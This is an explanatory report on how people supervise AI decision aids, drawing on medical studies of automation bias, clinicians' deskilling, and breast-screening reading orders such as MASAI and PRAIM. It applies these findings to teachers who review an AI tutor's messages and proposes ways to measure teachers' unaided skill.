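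Physicians given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the scores cover all six cases, as they appear to, the drop on the three with faulty advice was probably larger.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of physicians in each group used the advice, although nobody required them to. A teacher who had to approve each message before it was sent would see the draft every time. The trial shows that 20 hours of training leaves plenty of room for error, but not that the training is useless, because it had no untrained group. Prompts at the moment of decision may do more. In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians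 who saw accuracy ratings beside each recommendation scored higher.

### Can a school rely on these experiments?

In all four of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a product in ordinary use should be.

| Study | Participants | Share of cases with wrong AI output | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 30% of test cases | 50 mammograms |
| Milan study, in AuntMinnieEurope | 6 radiologists | 30% | Three rounds, at least a month apart |
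| Taib and colleagues | 10 screening readers | 47% | Two readings, six weeks apart |
| Trial of ChatGPT advice | 44 physicians | 50% in the faulty-advice group | 75 minutes |

Sánchez warns against applying the results of Dratsch and colleagues directly in practice, partly for this reason and partly because the AI was simulated. Schools certainly should not use the percentages in a risk assessment. But high error rates may well have made the participants more careful, since an AI that is wrong in a third of cases gives people many chances to grow suspicious. Both the checking rule and the rare-target studies predict that people would catch a smaller share of the errors if errors were rarer.

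An experiment with many AI failures can show how people handle those failures, but not whether patients or students are worse off overall. Suppose a screening AI misses 10% of cancers and readers catch 32 percentage points fewer of those, as they did in the study by Taib's team in Nottingham. Overall detection would fall by about three percentage points, and better detection of the other 90% could make up for it.

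Despite the small samples, the finding that wrong advice can mislead experts is fairly secure. All four experiments found that it made experts' decisions worse, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a larger simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the level people reached without it. It is much less certain how much seniority protects experts, because the groups are tiny. The Milan study had only two radiologists at each level of experience.

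Experience may help more against false alarms than against omissions. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans. When an AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. The Nottingham readers, who were also experienced, coped well with false alarms but missed many of the cancers that the AI had left unmarked. An experienced teacher might likewise reject a strange hint but fail to notice that the AI tutor had ignored a student's misconception.

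People can be at least as sceptical of a machine as of a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* studied radiologists who gave a second opinion on mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had read first. The odds that they would overturn a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI, possibly because the AI's mistakes were easier to see. In any case, a second reader whose job is to agree or disagree can remain quite sceptical, and a supervising teacher has a similar job.

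Almost none of these studies followed anyone for long, and for a school this is the most important objection. They show that people are susceptible to a wrong suggestion on a particular day, not that their checking declines over months. Hall notes that the Nottingham readers had little previous experience of using AI, so habit can't explain their results. The flight simulator sessions added up to two hours. Evans and colleagues collected data for nine months but compared two settings, not early and late readings. The studies of medical alerts that did follow clinicians over time gave mixed results. Long studies of AI advice are rare, though one in radiation oncology lasted a year.

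The evidence therefore supports a prediction about how well a teacher will check more than a prediction about how fast the checking will get worse. A teacher who supervises a reliable AI tutor alongside other work will probably catch a smaller share of errors than if they were expecting them. Much of that drop could come in the first hours or days. If so, a school that uses the first month as its baseline may see a steady catch rate through the year and conclude that checking has not declined, even though teachers had become less careful before measurement began.

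### When relying on the machine is rational

People who rely on a good decision aid often do better on average, even though they do worse when it is wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same whatever the AI's error rate, the feedback would help on average as long as the AI was wrong less than about three-quarters of the time. If the AI was wrong once in 50 cases, the average gain would be about 13 points.

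Other results from breast screening suggest the same. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* found that 12 radiologists were more accurate with an AI than without it and spent more of their time looking at suspicious areas. Concentrating on the areas the AI marks is efficient as long as the marks are usually right, but it could leave a cancer elsewhere in the image with less attention. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, the radiologist who led the Milan experiment, discusses the Nottingham results alongside a study published a week later, in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists.

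People's skill without the AI may be part of the explanation. A general radiologist has a lot to gain from a good AI's advice on mammograms. A maths teacher who could write an excellent hint unaided has less to gain from the AI tutor's version, but may accept it to save time. A human tutor covering an unfamiliar topic has more reason to rely on the AI, but is also less able to recognise its mistakes.

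Relying on an AI tutor also makes sense only while its error rate stays low. Hall quotes an editorial on the Nottingham study in which the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that people who are used to an AI performing well may overlook a change in its performance after a software update. Under the checking rule, if an update takes an AI tutor from one error in 1,000 messages to one in 50, careful checking immediately becomes worthwhile, but the teacher's habits still reflect months of nearly perfect drafts. The same can happen without an update when a class moves on to a topic that the AI tutor handles badly.

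A school can therefore reasonably let teachers check less when the current version of the system has a measured, low error rate on the topic and a missed error would be easy to correct. The low error rate then protects students, and the teacher's approval adds little. The school might do better to give the teacher other work than to keep paying for approvals, and it should not tell parents that a teacher has checked every message.

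## Keeping teachers able to judge without the AI

A teacher who checks only some of an AI tutor's messages still has to take over when the tutor goes wrong, which requires skills that watching doesn't exercise. Bainbridge (1983) described this problem for operators of automated industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation*. Operators monitor the automatic system and may have to step in if it fails. They then need to diagnose the fault and control the process by hand, but they develop those skills by running the plant themselves, which the machine now does.

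Bainbridge observed that physical skills deteriorate when people don't use them, so a once-experienced operator who has only been monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". *AI and the ironies of automation* applies this line to people who check the output of language models. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that when a person has to intervene, something has probably already gone wrong, so the operator may need to be as skilled as possible. An operator who has only been monitoring would face these cases with little recent practice.

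Suppose a student writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, and the AI tutor's draft suggests finding a common denominator. A supervising teacher can recognize this as sound advice and approve it. A teacher working alone would have to work out why the student added the numerators and added the denominators, and might conclude that the student sees a fraction as two separate numbers. That teacher could ask whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2, which would show the student that the answer is smaller than one of the numbers they added. Approving the draft gives the teacher no practice in working out the cause of a mistake or choosing a question that addresses it.

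Teachers who supervise an AI tutor get more practice than an operator who only watches, because they rewrite some of its drafts. But as the tutor improves, they have fewer drafts to rewrite, so they get less practice.

### Detecting adenomas before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that professionals can get worse at working unaided. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma or cancer. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

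At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. A random schedule determined which days the system was on. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with unaided ones from the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures with the AI in place. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience.

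| Colonoscopies | Number | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before it arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At their earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. The rate fell at all four centres, and only four of the doctors improved. However, the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, with no sign that they missed more of these most dangerous growths. Advanced adenomas were rare in both periods, though.

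Omer Ahmad of University College London called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, in a commentary quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. Sánchez's 2026 review of the research found no other direct evidence.

### Did the doctors change, or the patients?

The adenoma detection rate is roughly the share of patients who have an adenoma multiplied by the doctor's chance of finding it. Nobody knows how many of the patients had one, so the rate alone can't show how often doctors found the adenomas that were there. A drop in the share of patients with adenomas from about 38% to about 30% would lower the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, even if doctors kept finding adenomas in 75% of the patients who had them.

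The patients differed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall in the detection rate. But they could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and they did not know why doctors had referred 37% of the patients.

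The doctors may also have been more rushed, since they were doing nearly twice as many procedures. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor inspects the bowel while taking the camera out. If doctors shortened this step, they would have found fewer adenomas even without losing any skill. Some of the fall could also be regression to the mean, where an unusually good result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The two centres with the highest detection rates before the AI arrived had the largest falls.

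Trials usually find that AI raises detection, yet these doctors found adenomas less often with AI (25.3%) than they had without it a few months earlier (28.4%). The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become so much less thorough that the AI only partly made up for it.

Even if the doctors did change, lack of practice seems an unlikely cause. They still performed 47% of their colonoscopies unaided, and three months is a short time in which to lose a skill built over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who got used to the AI became less motivated and less focused without it. In that case, the doctors lost a habit of careful searching rather than the ability to recognise an adenoma. If teachers lose concentration in the same way, extra practice may not restore it.

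In a letter to the journal about the study, published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that people practise a task less when a tool reliably takes it over, and turn their attention to other parts of the job. They consider this harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills that people need when the AI is absent or misleading. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

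### Results from Norway and Japan

The largest contrary result from 2026 is in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres.

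| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided performance changed significantly between the first phase and the last, but the results don't rule out a moderate decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%, so it includes a drop nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it. They may never have relied on it much, and so had little opportunity to lose skill.

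Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were switching between working with and without the AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether by the final measurement.

A study from Japan makes that explanation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed doctors for three years at a hospital where half the examination rooms had AI. These doctors also switched between working with and without AI, but their unaided detection did not decline. Those who started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving, while the others showed no significant change.

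*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the Japanese study, calls this reassuring. It also notes that the study covered a single centre, did not assess beginners and had developers of the AI system on the research team. The doctors might have improved through experience alone over the three years, which could hide some harm from the AI.

The Japanese data also prompted an argument about whether detection rates measure what matters. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors had found more cancers without the AI, and suggested that it distracts them with trivial growths. *Reply to Henry and East* reports 31 cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the group with it, but attributes the gap to small numbers and unmeasured differences between patients, since the cancers averaged about two centimetres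 across and would have been hard to miss. A school that counted every correction equally could have a similar problem, because a teacher might fix more emojis and fewer misconceptions.

The colonoscopy studies don't establish that experienced people lose their skills within months of getting a decision aid. One study found a decline that has several other possible causes, and two found no decline. None of the studies randomly assigned doctors to use AI or go without it for the whole period. The risk is plausible enough for a school to measure its teachers' unaided skill, but it shouldn't assume that they are getting worse.

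### A year in radiation oncology

Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, studied radiation treatment planning, which is closer to tutoring in one respect because several different answers can be acceptable. A plan has to deliver enough radiation to a tumour while sparing the healthy tissue around it. They followed an AI planning system for its first year of routine use at a North American hospital group with five sites. The AI proposed a plan, and specialists reviewed and adjusted it. The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists, seven dosimetrists (who design the treatment plans) and eight administrators.

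The hospital's own figures showed that planning was 15% faster and the plans were slightly better. But the researchers also watched people work in 52 sessions, held five workshops and conducted 24 interviews, which raised concerns. One dosimetrist, who normally made three or four candidate plans by hand, often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's. A senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting," and explained that he sensed less often when a plan was wrong.

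By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. When the researchers asked "a couple of" them to make a plan from scratch during a workshop, they managed it but took longer than they used to. The exercise was informal and the paper gives no earlier timings, so the result supports the participants' accounts but doesn't show how much skill they had lost.

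The participants also had reasons to notice a decline. Many initially saw AI as a threat to their jobs, and one group later used records of the AI's mistakes to argue against staff cuts. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. Someone who expects to get worse may mistake one slow afternoon for a loss of skill. But specialists have little to gain from admitting that they approve plans too quickly.

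When participants raised these concerns, the researchers updated the software to show who had changed earlier plans, what they had changed, when and why. A note might explain, for example, that a foreign patient's visa limited the choice of treatment, a fact unavailable to the AI. Participants said that seeing colleagues overrule the AI helped them decide when to rely on it and kept their manual skills sharper, but the researchers did not test this separately. A similar note in a tutoring system might explain that a teacher replaced a hint because the class had not yet covered negative numbers.

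A minority of the staff kept in practice in their own ways. One made at least one plan a week without the AI. Another set aside a weekly session to draw the outlines for treatment by hand, and recorded it as quality assurance so it would count as work. A physicist ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the AI's output, and the closest guess won a coffee. The bet keeps people thinking, but it rewards them for predicting the AI rather than for judging what the patient needs.

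### When the teacher learns from the AI tutor

People can also learn from working with an AI. Tutors in the LearnLM trial said they had learned questioning techniques from the AI's drafts, and the stronger Japanese doctors may have learned from their AI too.

But the same teacher may become a less independent judge, a concern the Saarland researchers also raised. A tutor who learned from LearnLM that good teaching means asking one more question could stop noticing when the questions had gone on too long. The approval rate would rise, and the tutor would sincerely report having improved.

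Suppose a teacher initially catches 75% of an AI tutor's bad hints. After a year of reading its messages, the teacher has come to judge hints by the tutor's standards, which are mistaken in a way that accounts for 40% of the bad hints. If the teacher now accepts all of those and still catches 75% of the rest, the catch rate falls to 45%. This could happen even if the teacher reads just as carefully and writes better hints than before on other topics.

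To find out whether a teacher has improved or only come to agree with the AI, a school needs the opinion of someone who doesn't use it. A subject teacher who hasn't supervised the AI tutor could read hints that the supervising teacher wrote in September and in March, without knowing when each was written. If the later hints resemble the AI's but don't help students more, the supervising teacher has probably picked up the AI's style more than what it does well.

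The nearest thing to a test of how AI changes teachers' work is a trial at a chain of private schools in Turkey, described in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026). Alp Sungu and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania randomly gave some of 193 teachers access to a ChatGPT-based assistant for ten weeks in spring 2025. The teachers used it mainly to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams. Their students found classes less interesting and enjoyable than the comparison group did. Exam results did not change overall but fell among students whose teachers had already been getting weaker results.

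Sungu suspects that weaker teachers used the material without changing it, while stronger ones revised it. The researchers did not observe lessons or examine the material, so they cannot confirm this. The result differs from the Tutor CoPilot trial, in which students of the lowest-rated tutors gained the most. Those tutors asked for help with one reply at a time and could see the student's message as they did so, which may have made poor suggestions easier to notice.

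Neither trial tested what the teachers could do once the AI was gone. In the Saarland study, tutors reported how capable they felt but were not tested. Nobody seems to have measured how well teachers diagnose misconceptions or write hints unaided, before and after months of supervising an AI tutor. The case for protecting these skills therefore rests on Bainbridge's argument and on mixed evidence from medicine.

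### Teachers who have only ever supervised

A new tutor who starts out by approving an AI's messages may never acquire the skill that an experienced teacher could lose. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, calls this "never-skilling" and warns that it may happen if clinicians rely on AI before developing core competence. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* raises the same concern about early-career doctors, who learn largely by doing the work.

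Never learning to judge without the AI could be more serious than deskilling, because a new tutor may not notice anything missing. The senior oncologist who felt his intuition rusting could compare it with how he used to work. Ehsan and colleagues found that veterans seemed to know when to distrust the AI, while less experienced staff sometimes felt falsely secure even in complex cases.

The Norwegian trial offers a little evidence on whether using AI teaches beginners to work without it. The less experienced doctors found polyps more often while the AI was on. Their unaided rate afterwards was still higher than at the start, but almost all of that gain disappeared after adjustment for the kinds of patients they saw. These doctors had each performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so they were not complete beginners, and some did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. However,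 a retrospective study by Orzeszko and colleagues, cited in *Reply to Henry and East*, found that using AI in initial training improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies.

A school or tutoring company can reduce the risk by having new staff tutor unaided before they supervise. It is hard to say how much practice they need. For colonoscopy, Pedersen and colleagues cite research suggesting that doctors need 325 procedures in men and 539 in women to reach adequate detection. Tutoring has no such figure, so a test of skill is a better guide than a fixed number of weeks. A new tutor could start supervising a topic after showing that they can diagnose its common mistakes and write suitable hints without help.

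A tutoring company also needs to think about where its future supervisors will come from. The LearnLM trial could rely on experienced teachers. If companies stop employing people to tutor without AI, they will eventually have to hire supervisors who learned to do that elsewhere or who have never done it.

### Choosing which skills to protect

Some skills do become unnecessary. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade says he once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

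A teacher can stop formatting worksheets by hand without much loss. But if a school relies on teachers to catch an AI tutor's bad hints, those teachers must still be able to recognise one. The skills worth protecting are those a teacher needs to find an error, correct it or take over the conversation.

| Skill | How much supervising exercises it | Unaided practice |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the misconception behind a wrong answer | Little, if the AI's draft already assumes one | Diagnose a few answers from the student's working alone |
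| Writing the next hint | Only when the teacher rewrites a draft | Tutor students by chat without the AI |
| Checking the subject matter | Some, if the teacher works through the problem | Solve the week's hardest questions without an answer key |
| Judging when a student should move on | Quite a lot, since tutors often edit for pace | Tutor alone, then discuss a transcript with a colleague |

How often teachers should practise without the AI is largely guesswork. The radiation specialists who practised weekly chose that interval themselves, and participants in a later workshop proposed monthly drills without testing them. An hour a week of unaided tutoring is a reasonable starting point for someone who supervises the AI most days. A teacher who teaches ordinary lessons most of the week already gets much of this practice and may need only an occasional session on topics they rarely teach.

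Practicing without the AI takes less time away from work in tutoring than in many other jobs, because the teacher is still helping real students. At the rates in the LearnLM workload test, a tutor who supervises the AI for ten hours a week would complete 412 chats. If the tutor spent one of those hours working without the AI, the total would fall to about 406, a loss of 1.4%. A school can also reserve that hour for difficult topics, where practice without the AI is probably most useful.

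Managers still have to agree to give teachers time to practise without the AI. When a physicist in the radiation study called for time to practise by hand, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." A contract or staff timetable should therefore set aside this time, since busy teachers will otherwise drop it first.

Regular unaided work may not be enough. The Polish doctors worked without AI almost half the time, and their detection rate still fell. If that fall was real, they needed something besides practice, perhaps feedback. A colleague could give teachers feedback by reading a few of their conversations after an unaided session and pointing out any misconceptions they missed.

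### Measuring a baseline

The school should test teachers' unaided skill before they begin to supervise, because afterwards it can't recover the starting point. One workable procedure uses real mistakes from the school's own students:

1. Collect 60 anonymised wrong answers, with the students' working, and divide them at random into three sets of 20.
2. Before teachers start supervising, have each of them take one set and write down the likely misconception and the next hint, without using any AI.
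3. Repeat this with the other sets after three months and after a year. Different teachers should take the sets in different orders, so that an easy set doesn't look like an improvement.
4. Give the same tests to a few teachers who don't supervise the AI tutor.
5. Ask two subject teachers who don't use the tutor to mark the answers without knowing who wrote them or when.

Including comparison teachers addresses the main weakness of the Polish study. If their scores also fall, the cause is probably something other than the AI, such as a tiring term.

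A test of 20 answers can reveal only a large change in one teacher. A teacher who can diagnose 80% of such mistakes will score 16 on average, but will score 13 or lower about 9% of the time by luck. Among ten such teachers, the chance that at least one scores that low is 60%. A school should therefore look at the group's average, and retest an individual before drawing conclusions about them. Even the average is imprecise in a small school. A school would need about 770 answers in each round, or 20 each from nearly 40 teachers, to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 74%. A large tutoring company could manage that, and several schools could pool their results.

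Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately. A school that did the same could use the two results to choose a remedy. If a teacher diagnoses mistakes well without the AI but approves its faulty drafts, the teacher still has the skill but isn't applying it, so more unaided practice will probably not help. If the unaided score has fallen too, the teacher needs to spend more time tutoring without the AI, and someone else should check that teacher's work on harder topics until the score recovers.

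## Choosing the point at which the teacher judges

A teacher who diagnoses students' mistakes well when working alone may still approve an AI tutor's faulty drafts, partly because the teacher sees the draft before thinking about the student's answer. A school can instead have the teacher judge the answer before seeing the draft, for example, or show the teacher only some of the AI's messages. Some errors will be hard for the teacher to find under any arrangement.

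| Order of judging | What reaches the human | Errors likely to stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Human first, AI second | Every case, then the AI's opinion | Those both miss, and those where the human wrongly dismisses the AI's warning |
| Both together | Every case, with the AI's marks already on it | Those the AI has not marked |
| AI first, human approves | A finished answer | Plausible answers that are wrong for this case |
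| AI sorts the cases | Only the cases the AI rates as doubtful | Those the AI rates as safe |
| Two independent judgements, then compared | Every case, with a further look at disagreements | Those where both make the same mistake |

Breast screening is the best place to compare these orders, because hospitals have tried several of them on very large numbers of women.

### Marks on the mammogram

Computer-aided detection is older software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram and leaves the radiologist to decide whether any need follow-up. US regulators approved it in 1998, and its use spread quickly after Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for it in 2002. Early results were poor. Seven facilities that had adopted it by 2002 called back 13.2% of women for further tests, up from 10.1% before, and did about 20% more biopsies per mammogram, but the number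 of cancers they found stayed at about 4.2 per 1,000 mammograms.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) analysed 625,625 mammograms that 271 US radiologists read between 2003 and 2009.

| | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Share of cancers found (sensitivity) | 85.3% | 87.3% |
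| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Sensitivity of the 107 radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

Chance could easily explain the differences in the first three rows. The last row is more worrying, because it compares radiologists with themselves. Lehman and colleagues advise interpreting it cautiously, because it comes from a subgroup, and those radiologists read only 12% of their mammograms without the software. Inexperience with the software does not explain the lack of benefit, because the overall results stayed the same when the researchers left out each radiologist's first year of using it.

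The number of false marks probably explains much of it. By Lehman and colleagues' most optimistic estimate, the software helps radiologists find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, but it also puts 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on those women's scans. Radiologists have to dismiss nearly all the marks, much as doctors dismiss most drug warnings. Lehman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to act on certain visible lesions if the software had not marked them.

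A randomised European trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, was more favourable, concluding that one reader with the software could be an alternative to two readers. In that trial the software replaced a second reader, whereas the US studies tested whether it improved readings that clinics were already doing.

### Sweden: deciding which scans get a second reader

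Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although nearly all the scans are normal. The Swedish trial of 105,934 women mentioned earlier, known as MASAI, used AI to decide which scans needed the second radiologist. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how it worked:

1. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
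2. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they read the scan before looking at any marks. The AI offered marks only on scans that scored 8 or more.
4. The radiologists had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The researchers showed the score first because they expected radiologists to miss fewer cancers in scans they knew were high-risk and to raise fewer false alarms over low-risk ones. Sorting the scans also made cancers much more common among the scans that got the most attention. The table covers the women in the AI group among the first 80,000 participants.

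| Risk score | Scans | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

The full results came in two papers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

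| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers (calculated from the published rates) | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which it narrowly did, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

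The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening. Others might never have caused harm, since 23 of the 76 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue.

MASAI provides little evidence about how radiologists read after years of working with AI. Lång and colleagues warn that if studies show AI to be safe, radiologists could come to rely on it too much. Recruitment lasted 20 months, and the published results don't show detection by month. Subtracting the interim figures from the final ones gives a rough check. The AI group had about 7.2 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 among the last 13,000 women, compared with 6.1 per 1,000 among those who joined earlier. These figures don't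 suggest a decline, but the last 13,000 women joined over about four months, and the detection rate depends on the AI as well as the radiologists.

The 16 radiologists also kept practicing without AI about half the time, because they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read. Radiologists at a hospital that used AI for every scan would not get that practice.

### Germany: an alert after the radiologist has decided

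In PRAIM, a study within Germany's breast-screening programme, the AI also sorted scans, but it could add a warning after the radiologist had made their own judgement. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each scan independently, and each could choose whether to use the AI.

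The AI labelled 57% of scans "normal" in the radiologist's list of unread scans. It rated another 1.5% as highly suspicious but did not reveal this at first. If the radiologist judged one of these suspicious scans normal, an alert showed where to look. The radiologist could then change the decision or keep it.

In PRAIM, radiologists saw an alert on 2,233 scans and changed their decision on 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer. That is about one cancer for every 11 scans with an alert, far better than thousands of false marks for each extra cancer. The AI was more selective, and it showed no alert to a radiologist who had already found the suspicious area. Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

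Radiologists rejected the alert on the other 1,156 scans. Nobody yet knows how many of those women had a cancer that the AI had flagged. Eisemann and colleagues plan to find out by following the women for two to three years.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women. The unadjusted rates were much closer, at 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists used the AI software for scans labelled "normal" and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group, so the researchers had to change their planned analysis. Several checks supported their method, but it provides weaker evidence than random assignment. The team also included staff of Vara, which makes the AI.

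Radiologists see the "normal" label before they see the scan. The median reading time was 16 seconds for scans with the label and 30 seconds for scans with neither a label nor an alert. The AI also scored the scans in the comparison group, but those radiologists didn't see the results, so it is possible to compare what happened in the two groups to scans the AI classified as normal.

| Scans the AI considered normal | AI group | Comparison group |
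|---|---|---|
| Scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a group of radiologists for discussion | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 scans | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The lower cancer rate in the AI group could mean that the label made radiologists less careful. But they sent just as many of these scans for discussion, which suggests they were still examining them. With so few cancers and no random assignment, the difference may be due to chance or to differences between the groups.

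In PRAIM, two radiologists still read every scan, so the number of readings did not fall. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the "normal" scans. Radiologists would have had 57% fewer scans to read, and the AI group's advantage in cancer detection would have shrunk only from 17.6% to 16.7%. However, the calculation leaves out any cancer in a "normal" scan that both the AI and the radiologists missed, because the data include only cancers that somebody found.

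Radiologists were still learning to use the AI during the study, and Eisemann and colleagues say the radiologists' behaviour may change as they get used to it. As in Sweden, the results do not show whether radiologists will look as carefully at a "normal" scan in the fifth year as in the first.

### Two judgements made separately

In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, the radiologists could not see the AI's result when they read the scans, so they could not rely on it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that a scan with a high enough AI score went to a joint discussion even if both radiologists had passed it. The study also paired the AI with one radiologist. According to *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*, that pair did about as well as two radiologists and raised fewer false alarms.

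The benefit of separate judgements depends on how often they make the same mistake. Suppose a teacher misses 25% of faulty hints and a checking program misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 5% of the faulty hints. If the program misses only hints that the teacher also misses, 20% get through. Two checks by the same AI model are likely to share most of their misses, so a school gains more from adding a different kind of check.

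### Better software or a better order?

MASAI and PRAIM both changed where radiologists directed their attention. MASAI gave second readings to roughly the riskiest tenth of scans, and PRAIM interrupted radiologists only when they were about to clear a scan that the AI had rated highly suspicious. These changes don't establish that earlier computer-aided detection failed because radiologists saw its marks at the wrong moment, or that MASAI and PRAIM succeeded because they fixed this.

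But the AI in MASAI was also much better than the software in the US studies. Software that produces thousands of false marks for each useful one would tire radiologists whether it or they went first. The studies also made different comparisons: the US studies added marks to ordinary readings, while MASAI replaced most second readings. Separating these explanations would require giving radiologists the same AI and randomizing whether it or they went first, which none of these screening studies did.

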